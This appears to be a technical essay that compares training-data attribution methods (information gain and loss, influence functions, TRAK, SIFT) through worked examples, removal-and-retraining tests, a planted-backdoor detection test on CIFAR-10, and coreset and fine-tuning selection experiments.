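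Hübotter and colleagues, whose method chooses fine-tuning data for one prompt, give the example of a prompt that asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. Searching for the nearest sentences returns one that states his age and one that gives his date of birth, while their method returns one about his age and one about his children. The second list is better for teaching a model the answer. But making a model forget his age would require removing both sentences in the first list.

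Greedy selection finds the best pair for information gain, starting with a copy and then adding $b$. It fails for information loss, where it removes $b$ first because $b$ alone has a loss of 0.40 nats and each copy only 0.22. It ends with a total loss of 0.51 nats when 0.94 was possible. Each copy's loss is small because the other copy remains in the dataset. Removing one still loses some information, because averaging two noisy labels is better than having one, whereas the redundant points in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* scored exactly zero.

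### Loss is gain seen from the other end

The two scores are linked by an identity. Adding and subtracting the query's prior entropy in the definition of information loss gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S;x_*) = \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(\mathcal{D};x_*) - \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(\mathcal{D}\setminus S;x_*)$$

The loss from removing a set is what the whole dataset provides minus what the remaining examples provide. For the two copies this is 1.02 − 0.09, which is 0.94 when computed from unrounded values. The first term is the same for every set, so the best set to remove is the one that leaves the worst examples to train on. The worst single example to train on is $b$, so the best pair to remove is the other two.

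The identity also turns diminishing returns from adding examples into growing losses from removing them, and vice versa. Removing an example loses exactly what it would add to the examples that remain. This remaining set shrinks with each removal, so if examples add more to smaller sets, each further removal loses more. Adding the first copy gains 0.51 nats and adding the second gains 0.11. Removing the first loses 0.22 nats and removing the second loses 0.72.

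*Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proves a version of this for any measure of a group's value that never falls as the group grows and has diminishing returns. The corresponding removal value is then superadditive, meaning that removing two groups with no examples in common loses at least as much value as the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The reduction in the query's variance meets both conditions in this dataset. Removing one copy raises the variance by 0.09 and removing both raises it by 0.89, while $b$ reduces it by 0.20 whatever else is present.

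The theorem doesn't apply to scores in nats, because the logarithm makes $b$ add more information when copies are already present. It adds 0.09 nats alone, 0.29 after one copy and 0.40 after both. The information loss from removing $b$ is therefore smaller once a copy is gone, so removing $a_1$ and $b$ together loses 0.51 nats, less than the sum of their separate losses, 0.22 and 0.40. For the copies, the redundancy is much stronger than this effect of the logarithm.

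Additive scores have neither increasing nor diminishing returns. Bach proves that a set function that is zero for the empty set is both submodular and supermodular exactly when it is a sum of individual scores. Subtracting the remaining examples' score from the full dataset's score then gives the score of the removed set. An additive method must therefore rank sets the same way for removal and for training, although in this dataset the best pair to remove differs from the best pair to train on.

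This applies even to the Shapley value, which accounts for interactions by averaging over every order in which the examples can be added. Reversing an order turns additions into removals, so information gain and information loss have the same Shapley values, 0.38 nats for each copy and 0.26 for $b$. Bai and Zhi show that in their idealised model the Shapley value divides what a group contributes equally among its members. Adding more copies would lower each copy's score, but the copies would still tie. In this dataset the duplicates have the two highest Shapley values, so selecting the top two examples gives the right pair to remove but not the right pair to train on.

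### Adding labels

The calculations so far have not used the labels. Suppose both copies have label 2 and $b$ has label 1. The fitted weights are then 1.78 and 0.80, slightly below the labels because the prior pulls them towards zero, and the prediction at the query is 2.18. The table shows the change in this prediction, both as estimated by an influence function and as computed by refitting the regression. It also shows both values for the case where every label is 1.

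| Removed | Estimate, labels 2 and 1 | Actual change | Estimate, all labels 1 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −0.099 | −0.18 | −0.049 | −0.09 |
| $b$ | −0.080 | −0.40 | −0.080 | −0.40 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | −0.20 | −1.78 | −0.10 | −0.89 |
| $a_1, b$ | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.13 | −0.49 |

With the first set of labels, the influence function ranks the two copies highest. They are also the pair with the largest joint effect, but the actual effect is nine times the estimate. This is partly because each copy has a leverage of 0.44, which makes its individual effect almost twice its estimate. Removing both copies also has ten times the effect of removing one, as the amplification formula of Hu and colleagues predicts for that leverage.

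Ranking by influence estimates gives the correct pair partly by luck. The leverage of $b$ is 0.80, so its actual effect is five times the estimate and more than twice the effect of a copy. If we ranked the examples by their exact individual effects, $b$ would come first and we would choose the wrong pair. Removing one example, refitting and choosing again by exact effects leads to the same mistake. The same procedure with influence estimates finds the correct pair, because it removes $a_1$ first and the estimate for $a_2$ jumps to −0.32 after refitting.

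Greedy removal with exact effects passed every test that Huang and colleagues ran, but they dropped less than 1% of the data, while here we drop two examples out of three. The failure on this dataset shows that the method can fail, but it is poor evidence about how often it does.

When every label is 1, the influence function ranks $b$ first. The residual on a copy is a ninth of its label and the residual on $b$ is a fifth of its label, so halving the copies' labels halves their scores and leaves the score of $b$ unchanged. Removing both copies still has the largest actual effect of any pair, at 0.89 against 0.49 for $b$ and one copy. With positive labels, the influence function ranks the copies first only if their label is more than 1.62 times that of $b$, but removing both has the largest effect of any pair whenever their label is more than half that of $b$.

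The first table stays the same because the labels affect the regression's mean but not its variance. The square root of the rise in variance is the typical size of the change before anyone knows the labels. It is 0.94 for the copies and 0.54 for $a_1$ and $b$, so information loss ranks the two pairs correctly for both sets of labels.

Information loss can also be wrong for the same reason. If the two copies have contradictory labels, 2 and −2, they cancel each other and the fitted first weight is zero. Removing both then leaves the prediction unchanged. The summed influence estimate is correctly zero, but the information loss is still 0.94 nats.

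Other modifications of influence functions do little for this dataset:

- RelatIF gives each copy a cosine of 0.83 and $b$ a cosine of 0.56. It ranks the copies first for both sets of labels but can't estimate their joint effect.
- Basu and colleagues' second-order correction to the parameters raises the estimate for removing the copies from 0.20 to 0.37, still far below 1.78.
- The correction in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* expands the query's loss instead. If the query's label is 2.5 and the loss is half the squared error, it estimates that removing the copies raises the loss by 0.08. The actual rise is 2.15.

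The last of these also does not reliably distinguish duplicates from other pairs. For a single query with this loss, its interaction between two examples is the product of their estimated effects on the prediction, which is 0.0098 for the two copies and 0.0079 for $a_1$ and $b$. Relative to the size of their effects, the method scores both pairs as equally redundant, because all three examples push the prediction the same way. It can separate two different reasons for a prediction only if its target includes other queries that depend on those reasons differently.

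### How noise controls the number of copies

With a noise of 0.25, one measurement of the first weight already removes 80% of its variance, so a copy can remove little more. A second measurement is worth more when the labels are noisier. The next table repeats the comparison of pairs at several noise levels.

| Noise σ² | Gain: two copies | Gain: copy and $b$ | Loss: two copies | Loss: copy and $b$ |
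|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 2.31 | 2.45 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.0079 | 0.0050 | 0.0079 | 0.0049 |

Information gain changes its choice between $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Once the model has learned $a_1$, a copy of $a_1$ lowers the query's variance by $\sigma^2/((1+\sigma^2)(2+\sigma^2))$, and $b$ lowers it by $0.25/(1+\sigma^2)$. The reduction from $b$ is larger when $\sigma^2$ is below 2/3, so the choice switches at that value.

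Hübotter and colleagues derive the same threshold in a more general form. Suppose that all feature vectors have length 1, that the method has chosen $x_1$, and that another candidate $x$ is unrelated to $x_1$. Then the method prefers $x$ to a repeat of $x_1$ if

$$\cos^2(x_*,x) > \frac{\lambda'}{2+\lambda'}\,\cos^2(x_*,x_1)$$

where $\lambda'$ plays the part of the noise. The squared cosines with our query are 0.8 for a copy and 0.2 for $b$, which again gives 2/3. At $\lambda' = 1$, an unrelated example needs only a third of the relevance of $x_1$ to be the better choice. As $\lambda'$ grows without limit, the method keeps selecting the same point, and as it approaches zero, only diversity matters.

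If there were more copies of $a_1$ to choose from, the noise would set how many of them information gain takes before it turns to $b$. After $n$ copies, it prefers $b$ when

$$0.25 > \frac{\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}{(\sigma^2+n)(\sigma^2+n+1)}$$

That means one copy at a noise of 0.25, two at 1, 11 at 10 and 101 at 100. This is sensible if the labels are that noisy, because averaging many measurements is then the best use of the data. But a user who wants ten varied images to explain a prediction would see ten copies of one photograph.

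The residual-query version, which Tailor and colleagues recommend as the default, switches at a noise of 1 instead of 2/3. Once the model has learned $a_1$, the output at $a_2$ has low variance, while the output at $b$ still has its full variance of 1. The exact rule penalizes $b$ for this variance, but the residual-query rule does not. At noise levels between 2/3 and 1, the residual-query rule therefore selects a more diverse subset than the exact rule it approximates.

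The numerical values of these thresholds don't carry over to a real network, because tangent features have no natural scale. If all the features here were ten times as long, the switch would come at a noise of 67. Hübotter and colleagues suggest interpreting high noise as fine-tuning with small steps. With small steps, a model learns only a little from each example, so it still benefits from seeing the example again.

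At a noise of 100, information gain and information loss agree closely, as Lemma 1 predicts. Both are close to the sum of the examples' individual scores, which are 0.0040 nats for each copy and 0.0010 for $b$, so two copies score higher than a copy and $b$. Information loss ranks the two copies higher at every noise level in this dataset, so the two criteria select the same pair only at noise levels where information gain no longer ranks the diverse pair higher.

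### Whether removal promotes diversity

Tailor and colleagues say in their abstract that their approach agrees with influence scores for single examples while "promoting diversity for subsets". This describes information gain well when noise is low. It needs substantial qualification for information loss, their original criterion, which takes redundancy into account but often does so by selecting redundant examples.

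For the pairs above, information loss ranks them as plain similarity would and does not account for the copies repeating each other. If we replace the 0.5 in the query's features with another number, information loss ranks a copy and $b$ above the two copies only if that number has absolute value greater than 1, so $b$ must be more relevant to the query than $a_1$ is. Summing squared kernel values gives the same rule at every noise level.

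Whether information loss ranks duplicates highest depends on whether the set is large enough to hold all of them. This example adds a third copy, $a_3$, and returns to a noise of 0.25 and a query of (1, 0.5). Among sets of two, information loss now scores a copy and $b$ highest, with 0.52 nats against 0.34 for two copies, because removing two copies leaves a third that supplies much of the same information. Among sets of three, it scores all three copies highest, with 1.06 nats against 0.63 for two copies and $b$. It tends to select either all of a redundant group or only a small part of it. With a budget of ten images it can therefore return a varied list, and with a larger budget it can replace much of that variety with one big cluster.

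This suits an auditor who needs to remove every copy of a photograph. Whether it also suits someone who wants a short, varied explanation depends on whether the clusters in the data happen to be larger than the list.

Greedy search can make information loss look as if it favours variety. In the dataset with two copies, when the noise is below 2/3, greedy information loss selects $b$ and then a copy, and so misses the better set, which is the two copies. The switch comes at the same noise level as for information gain because, by the identity between loss and gain, the first removal depends on a comparison of the same two remainders. Above 2/3, the search selects a copy first, which moves the other copy up the ranking, and it then finds the duplicates. Variety in the output of greedy information loss is therefore weak evidence that the criterion itself favours variety.

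The check that Tailor and colleagues ran against greedy information loss can't detect this problem. With a noise of 0.25, greedy information gain and greedy information loss both choose a copy and $b$. Information gain would therefore recover 100% of what greedy information loss achieves, but only 55% of what the best pair would give.

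## Tests by removal and retraining, and by planted backdoors

With three training examples, researchers can score every subset and see which attribution method finds the best one. A network trained on 50,000 images has too many subsets for this, so they test methods indirectly. In a brittleness test, they remove the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrain, and check whether the new model misclassifies the query. They can also plant a backdoor, so that they know in advance which training examples cause the prediction.

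### The brittleness test

Tailor and colleagues run the test in four steps:

1. Train a network on all the data and choose test inputs that it classifies correctly as queries.
2. For each query, let the attribution method choose a subset of a given size. Remove the subset and retrain from scratch.
3. If the new network gets the query wrong, count the query as flipped. Otherwise, try the next larger size.
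4. For each size, report the share of queries that have flipped at that size or a smaller one.

They credit the protocol to *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023), but Singla and colleagues say they replicated an earlier approach. It came from the same group as *Datamodels* (2022), which trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and fitted an additive score for each training image. Singla and colleagues replaced the fixed list of subset sizes with a bisection search, which repeatedly narrows the range of sizes in which the prediction flips. Tailor and colleagues returned to a fixed list, adapting the setup of Bae and colleagues.

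Bae and colleagues guarded more carefully against chance. They used only queries that networks from five random seeds all classified correctly, and counted a flip only if the query was misclassified on average over three retraining runs. Tailor and colleagues retrained once per subset, with the same initial parameters and data order, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. Fixing the order can't remove all chance variation, because removing examples changes the data the network is trained on. Stopping at the first flip also makes it more likely that a chance flip is counted. If a borderline query has an independent 5% chance of flipping by luck at each of six sizes, it has a 26% chance of flipping at least once.

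Flips that happen by chance raise the curves of all methods, including random removal, so the useful measure is a method's lead over random removal. Tests on image generators also use random removal as a control. A generator has no label to flip, so *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) removes the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrains, generates the image again from the same random seed, and measures how much it has changed. In similar tests, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that random removal left the generated images nearly indistinguishable from the originals, while removing the training images chosen by its own methods visibly changed the composition, style or content of the generated images.

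### Results on three datasets

Tailor and colleagues tested their methods on two image datasets and one text dataset. The last row of the table is approximate.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two hidden layers | ResNet-9 | BERT |
| Queries | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Examples removed | 50 to 300 | 200 to 1,200 | 20 to 120 |
| Largest removal, as a share of the query's class | 20% | 24% | 10% |

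In the Fashion-MNIST experiments, which used a quarter of the training set, all three certainty methods flipped more queries than any baseline at every subset size, and the gap widened as the subsets grew. The residual-query version of information gain usually flipped the most. The closest baseline was the influence function with EK-FAC.

On CIFAR-10, information gain did best for small and medium subsets and information loss was slightly ahead for the largest, but TRAK's curve mostly overlapped with theirs. On RTE, EK-FAC tended to do best for small subsets, with information loss and exact information gain catching up for larger ones. The residual-query version did worse than exact information gain there, but better than the other baselines.

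These are good results for scores that don't try to predict the loss, since the test measures something closer to loss than to uncertainty. The images that the certainty methods select clearly affect the network.

It is less clear that scoring whole sets is the reason. The widening gap on Fashion-MNIST fits this explanation, because additive scores should do worse as groups grow and interactions accumulate. However, TRAK's scores are additive, and it nearly tied on CIFAR-10 with subsets of up to 1,200 images. Information gain also did about as well as information loss, although the two can choose very different sets when the assumed noise is low. This is possibly because tuning led to a high noise level, where both criteria are close to a sum of individual scores. One could check this by ranking examples by their individual information loss, removing the top ones without greedy updating,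 and seeing how many fewer flips result. Tailor and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

There is also some direct evidence that assuming additivity loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Datamodels* used its additive scores to predict the effects of removing 10 to 1,280 images chosen for a particular query. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining. This figure pools many queries, removal sizes and ways of choosing the images, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty on this dataset is in estimating the individual scores, which *Datamodels* did with an enormous amount of retraining.

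### Same-class candidates, tuning and ensembles

Tailor and colleagues restricted the methods' selections to training examples with the query's label. Bae and colleagues did not restrict their attribution methods this way, but Singla and colleagues found the restriction critical for theirs. The restriction helps the certainty scores most, because they have no sign and can't separate helpful classes from harmful ones on their own. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that it may have amplified their results.

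The methods also didn't get equal tuning. Tailor and colleagues tuned the observation noise by removing examples and retraining, which is almost the same as the final test. This was legitimate because they used separate queries for tuning and testing. Among the baselines, however, EK-FAC used a rule of thumb for its damping, and TRAK may have run with its default of no regularisation.

In the hyperparameter experiments of Wang and colleagues, regularisation alone had a large effect, and the best settings varied between datasets, so a default that works well on one can be poor on another. The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Gradients from the fifth training epoch gave the best scores for a small network on handwritten digits but did poorly for a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues didn't measure flips, so we can't tell from their results how many more queries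 a tuned baseline would flip. But tuning could easily decide a near tie like the one on CIFAR-10. The lead on Fashion-MNIST is larger, and I expect less of it to disappear, though only a comparison with equal tuning could settle this.

Tailor and colleagues also gave every method only the final checkpoint of a single trained network. This restriction is realistic, since people often have just one finished model, but it affects some methods much more than others. Bae and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to compare scores from one network with scores from ten on Fashion-MNIST.

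| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TRAK's score more than triples with ten networks, which is how its inventors intended it to be used, so Tailor and colleagues compared against a much weaker version. The certainty methods might also improve with several networks, but the experiments don't test this. The restriction to a final checkpoint also rules out SOURCE, which uses six checkpoints from one training run. In the removal tests of Bae and colleagues, SOURCE was better than TRAK and EK-FAC at finding examples whose removal flipped a prediction.

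Tailor and colleagues leave out another strong competitor, the method of Singla and colleagues, which ranks training images by their similarity to the query using features from a single network trained on the images without labels. On CIFAR-10, removing up to 1,280 images chosen this way flipped 55% of the queries, compared with 28% for TRAK with 20 networks and 31% for datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks. Tailor and colleagues' own similarity baseline uses the classifier's features, which worked less well for Singla and colleagues.

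The success of this method also limits what a brittleness test can show. It never examines the network whose predictions it is supposed to explain, yet it finds images that the network depends on. A high share of flips is therefore good evidence that the removed images mattered, but not that the method has identified how this particular network uses them.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a pattern that makes a model give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. Tailor and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 by adding black-and-white patterns, three pixels by three, to the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images. Each class had its own pattern and 50 poisoned images, which they relabeled as the next class in the list. For example, cats with the cat pattern were labeled "deer". The trained network then misclassified nearly all test images with these patterns, while its accuracy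 on clean images stayed the same.

The queries were 100 test images with the patterns. For a cat with the cat pattern, the correct results are the 50 poisoned cats in the training set. Recall at 50 is the share of these among a method's top 50 results. The mean reciprocal rank is the average, over the queries, of one divided by the rank of the first poisoned image, or zero if none appears in the top 100.

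| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Feature similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Information gain, exact | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information gain, residual query | 0.974 | 0.998 |

Information loss found all 50 poisoned images, while TRAK did no better than chance. EK-FAC often ranked one poisoned image near the top but found only about three of the 50 on average.

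A likely reason is that influence scores depend on the residual. The attack works almost every time, so the network presumably fits the poisoned training images well and their residuals are small. The images are also redundant, because removing one would leave 49 others and hardly weaken the backdoor. A low score can therefore be a correct estimate of the effect of removing one image, yet be of little use for finding the 50 images that together cause the prediction.

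But feature similarity found over 98% of the poisoned images without estimating any effect of removal, and its recall differed from that of information loss by less than two percentage points. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer an uncertainty calculation to a simple search for similar images. Engel and colleagues also detected nearly all their poisoned images by looking at the nearest neighbours under a tangent kernel.

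The candidate pool probably made the search easier too. Choosing 50 images at random from all 50,000 would give a recall of about 0.001, but the reported value for random selection is 0.011. Choosing from 5,000 would give a recall of 0.010 and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.044, close to the reported 0.045. This suggests that the methods again chose only among images with one label. For the cat query, the pool would then contain 4,950 clean deer and the 50 poisoned cats, so a method could find the poisoned images by recognising cats, without recognising the pattern.

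The test also favors methods that select redundant examples, because all 50 target images share a pattern, a class and a wrong label, and the list has exactly 50 places. Information loss suits this task well because removing some members of a redundant group moves the others up its ranking. A method that filled ten places with poisoned images and the other 40 with different influences on the prediction would have a recall of only 0.2, although its list might explain the prediction better.

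When the noise is low, information gain moves on from near-copies to other examples, but about 49 of the 50 images it selected here were poisoned. It seems to have run at a noise level high enough that it keeps selecting near-copies. The exact and residual-query versions also gave identical results, which fits this explanation because the two rules converge as the noise rises. Apart from the backdoor, the setup was the same as in the CIFAR-10 removal test, so this result also supports the suspicion that the certainty methods were close to additive in that test.

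### The smallest removal that flips a prediction

A brittleness curve summarises many queries, but a related question is how few training examples would have to be removed to change one particular prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied this for binary text classification with logistic regression. Their simple algorithm uses influence functions to estimate how removing each example would change the predicted probability. It then adds examples to the removal set, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects, until the summed effects would move the prediction across the decision threshold. A second algorithm updates the model as if that set had been removed, re-estimates the effect of each example in the set, and looks for a smaller set within it.

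With BERT features, rescoring shrank the average set from 484 examples to 303 for movie reviews and from 484 to 135 for student essays. The second algorithm proposed a set for 79% of the movie reviews, and retraining confirmed a flip for 72%. For tweets, the figures were 90% and 68%, so about a quarter of the proposed sets didn't flip the prediction. The algorithm found a set for only 9% of essays.

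Yang and colleagues want to help people contest automated decisions. In one of their examples, a model wrongly classified a positive film review as negative, and removing a single training review would have reversed the classification. That training review was negative and, like the misclassified one, mentioned sex and drugs, but the two had little else in common. A person could reasonably argue that it shouldn't have determined the result.

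The size of the set also measures something the predicted probability doesn't, since Yang and colleagues found that removing a small set would overturn some of the model's high-confidence predictions. Small removals can also flip predictions when the dataset is very large. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, Singla and colleagues flipped 16 of 30 predictions by removing fewer than 130 images for each. Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing images because it takes away support for one class and adds support for another. On CIFAR-10, they flipped 47% of predictions by mislabeling fewer than 30 images for each.

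Average scores such as the linear datamodeling score can't detect this, because random subsets rarely leave out all the examples that support one prediction. Retraining without a specific set of examples can confirm that a specific prediction flips. If removing 130 images flips a prediction reliably across training runs, the smallest set that does so has at most 130 images, however the method found them. But if a method fails to find a small set, the prediction may be robust or the search may have been poor.

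Yang and colleagues point out that several different sets may each flip the same prediction when removed, so a small set isn't necessarily the only explanation. If a prediction needs support from two groups of examples, for instance, removing either group flips it, and the smaller group isn't more responsible just because it is smaller.

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) make the search easier by changing the model. They keep a trained network's features but replace its final classifier with a simpler one, such as a vote among the nearest training examples. To flip a prediction, they remove the nearest examples with the predicted label until the vote changes, then try to shrink the set. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, this worked for every query, with a median of 211 removals. The simple algorithm of Yang and colleagues worked for only 27% of queries, with a median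 of 51. The medians aren't comparable because the second covers only the predictions that algorithm flipped, which were probably the easier ones.

On a task with three classes, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues proposed sets to remove for 90% of queries, but fewer than 1% of queries flipped. Su and colleagues think this is because the algorithm's decision threshold only makes sense for two classes, so the result is weak evidence about the two-class tasks it was designed for. The perfect record of Su and colleagues' own procedure is also less impressive than it looks, because removing enough neighbours with one label will eventually change a vote, and the procedure checks the vote as it removes them.

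Both approaches keep the features fixed when they remove examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, the features come from a network trained on all the data, including the examples later removed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sets explain the simpler classifier's decisions. The original network might keep its prediction if it were retrained without those examples.

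## Tests by training on the chosen subset

Training on the chosen subset alone reverses the removal test, which trains on everything except the subset. The subset has to contain everything the network needs, because no other data can make up for what is missing. It also has to serve many queries, because a network trained only on deer would get any deer query right.

### One subset for many queries

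Information gain extends to many queries by measuring the uncertainty about all their outputs together. Let $V_A$ be the covariance matrix of the queries' outputs after the certainty model has learned the set $A$, and let $c_x$ list the covariances between candidate $x$'s output and each query's output. Tailor and colleagues show that the greedy rule should then add the candidate with the largest

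$$\frac{c_x^\top V_A^{-1}\,c_x}{\sigma^2+v_x^A}$$

To make this easier to compute, they replace $V_A^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\frac{\|c_x\|^2}{\sigma^2+v_x^A}$$

The numerator is now a sum over separate queries, so the rule doesn't account for overlap between them. Suppose the three queries are a truck and two nearly identical deer. Each output has variance 1, and the two deer outputs have a correlation of 0.99. One candidate would remove half the variance of each deer output, and another would remove 80% of the truck's. The simplified rule ranks the first candidate higher, by 1.0 to 0.8. The full rule ranks the second higher, which provides 0.80 nats of information about the three outputs together, compared with 0.35 for the first.

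Dropping the interaction may do no harm in this test. The simplified rule is exactly the greedy rule for reducing the total variance of the queries, which counts every query separately. Accuracy also counts every test image separately, even when some are similar, so total variance is arguably the better target.

The residual-query version also drops the denominator, but with 500 queries it ranks candidates by a sum of 500 squared inner products. A vector database can't find the largest such sum with a single search, so the version's main practical advantage doesn't carry over directly to 500 queries.

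For the additive methods, Tailor and colleagues average each training example's scores over the queries and select the examples with the highest averages. Influence scores are linear in the query's gradient, so this is the same as scoring every example against the queries' average gradient. If an example strongly helps half the queries and equally harms the other half, its average is zero. Information gain squares each covariance before adding, so the same example gets a high score. This difference could affect the results, even though it is unrelated to interactions between training examples.

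### Small training sets for CIFAR-10

Tailor and colleagues used 500 CIFAR-10 test images as queries and chose coresets of 100 to 5,000 training images (0.2% to 10% of the data). They then trained a ResNet-9 on each coreset alone and measured its accuracy on the remaining test images.

Information gain did best at almost every coreset size. With 500 images it reached 35.3%, compared with 30.8% for random selection, 23.2% for influence functions with EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. With 1,000 images its lead over random selection was smaller (44.2% versus 40.8%). The residual-query version stayed close to exact information gain, especially for larger coresets. All the additive baselines did worse than random selection.

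Information loss did much worse than information gain, as one would expect from a score for removal. The gap also suggests that information gain benefited from scoring the set as a whole, a benefit for which the removal and backdoor tests gave little evidence. At very high noise, both criteria reduce to the same sum of individual scores, and Tailor and colleagues tuned the noise for each method separately. If information gain had succeeded only by adding up individual scores, information loss could have matched it, provided the noise values they tried went high enough.

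The experiment tests attribution and is not a practical way to train on less data, because the features come from a network trained on all 50,000 images and the selection also uses 500 labeled queries. Training on those 500 queries plus 500 random training images should give about 40.8%, the result for 1,000 random images, compared with 35.3% for the 500 chosen images.

Training was also very short. Tailor and colleagues trained on every coreset for 24 epochs. If they also kept the batch size at 512, a network trained on 500 images received only about 24 updates, compared with over 2,300 for the full data. The accuracies for small coresets may therefore partly reflect how quickly a network learns from the chosen images, and longer training might change the ranking of the methods.

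### What class quotas fix

The additive methods chose very uneven numbers of images from the ten classes, so Tailor and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal quotas for each class. This greatly improved all four additive baselines, and the best of them often outperformed information loss. Both versions of information gain still performed best.

Much of what the baselines had lacked was therefore variety in the labels, which a quota provides without calculating uncertainty. Random selection could beat methods that examine every image in detail because it already has this variety. A random set of 500 images includes 50 from each class, give or take about seven.

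Variety within classes could explain the remaining gap, since a quota can't prevent a method from choosing 50 near-identical deer images. But information gain also used tuned noise and squared its covariances before summing them. Ranking images by their individual information gain, with the same quotas, would show more cleanly how much accuracy the greedy updates add.

### SIFT: choosing data for one prompt

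A language model can also train on a chosen subset just before it answers a prompt. Hübotter and colleagues choose this subset with SIFT ("Selects Informative data for Fine-Tuning"). Like information gain, SIFT minimises the variance at the query, but with $\lambda'$ in place of the noise. Its text embeddings come from a separate model with 355 million parameters.

The tests of SIFT used the Pile, which has 210 million training sequences of text from many sources. For each test text, a vector search first finds the 200 nearest sequences. SIFT then makes 50 greedy choices from these, and may choose the same sequence repeatedly. The language model takes one gradient step on each choice, in order. With a pool of 1,000 candidates, SIFT adds less than 5% to the time of a nearest-neighbour search.

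The next table shows bits per byte for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, as a percentage of the value before fine-tuning. Lower values mean the model predicts the text better. The "most uncertain" method repeatedly chooses whichever of the 200 neighbours has the highest uncertainty under the embedding model. This spreads the choices out without taking into account their relevance to the prompt.

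| Source of the text | 50 nearest | Nearest one, 50 times | Most uncertain | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 53.8 |
| US patents | 80.3 | 108.8 | 85.6 | 62.9 |
| GitHub | 42.1 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Wikipedia | 66.3 | 121.2 | 67.5 | 62.7 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 122.4 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 69.6 | 121.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| All | 78.3 | 133.3 | 80.2 | 73.5 |

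SIFT leads nearest neighbours by 4.8 points overall, with standard errors of about half a point for each method. The lead is much larger on grants, patents and code, perhaps because these contain a lot of repeated boilerplate, but SIFT has no lead on court opinions or mathematics. Choosing the most uncertain neighbours did slightly worse overall than choosing the nearest, so variety without relevance didn't help. SIFT also led on GPT-2-large and on Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

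Some of SIFT's gain came from selecting less varied data. For some prompts it selected a single sequence all 50 times, and on these it beat 50 different neighbours by a large margin. But repeating the nearest sequence for every prompt made the model much worse than no fine-tuning. SIFT's advantage is therefore that it adjusts the amount of repetition to each prompt, which a fixed diversity bonus can't do.

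SIFT was also fairly insensitive to its parameter $\lambda'$. For every value tested between $10^{-8}$ and 10, it did at least about as well as nearest neighbours on every part of the Pile. The embeddings all have length 1, which gives $\lambda'$ a fixed scale.

The uncertainty remaining after selection had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's error after fine-tuning. This is more direct evidence for a certainty score than a comparison of final accuracies, because it relates the score to the model's actual performance. But the correlation is across prompts, so it shows that the score can identify prompts for which the data are inadequate. It does not show that the score correctly ranks different subsets for the same prompt.

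Hübotter and colleagues use this uncertainty to decide when to stop. They estimate the model's improvement after $n$ choices as $1/s_n$, where $s_n$ is the remaining standard deviation and $s_0 = 1$. Fine-tuning stops when this estimate falls below $\alpha n$, where $\alpha$ sets the improvement required per step. Prompts for which useful data exist therefore get more steps, and the measured improvements were roughly proportional to the computation used.

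### Redundancy penalties in pretraining

Findings on diversity are less consistent in more recent work on language models. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) selects documents while a model is training. It uses a linear function of each candidate's embedding to predict how well the candidate's gradient aligns with the gradient on the target tasks, which are five reasoning benchmarks. The model trains on the candidates with the highest predictions, and *DAiSy* uses their actual gradient scores from this training to keep updating the linear function.

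To study redundancy, they limited the pool to 10 billion tokens and trained a 124-million-parameter model on 33.6 billion, so it had to see some documents repeatedly. They tried subtracting four penalties from the score:

- **Count:** how often the model has already trained on the document, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Embedding:** how similar the document's embedding is to those already chosen for the batch.
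- **Gradient:** how closely its gradient lines up with the gradients of the rest of the batch.
- **Momentum:** how closely its gradient lines up with a running average of recent gradients.

| Penalty | Loss on target tasks | Loss on general web text | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.325 | 3.081 | 42.6% |
| Count | 3.352 | 2.934 | 78.5% |
| Embedding | 3.369 | 2.991 | 59.1% |
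| Gradient | 3.313 | 3.044 | 49.1% |
| Momentum | 3.305 | 3.043 | 48.5% |

All four penalties increased variety and lowered the loss on general web text. But on the target tasks, the count and embedding penalties made results worse, and only the two gradient penalties improved them, by 0.012 and 0.020. These improvements are small, and Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so they could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument for comparing gradients instead of inputs.

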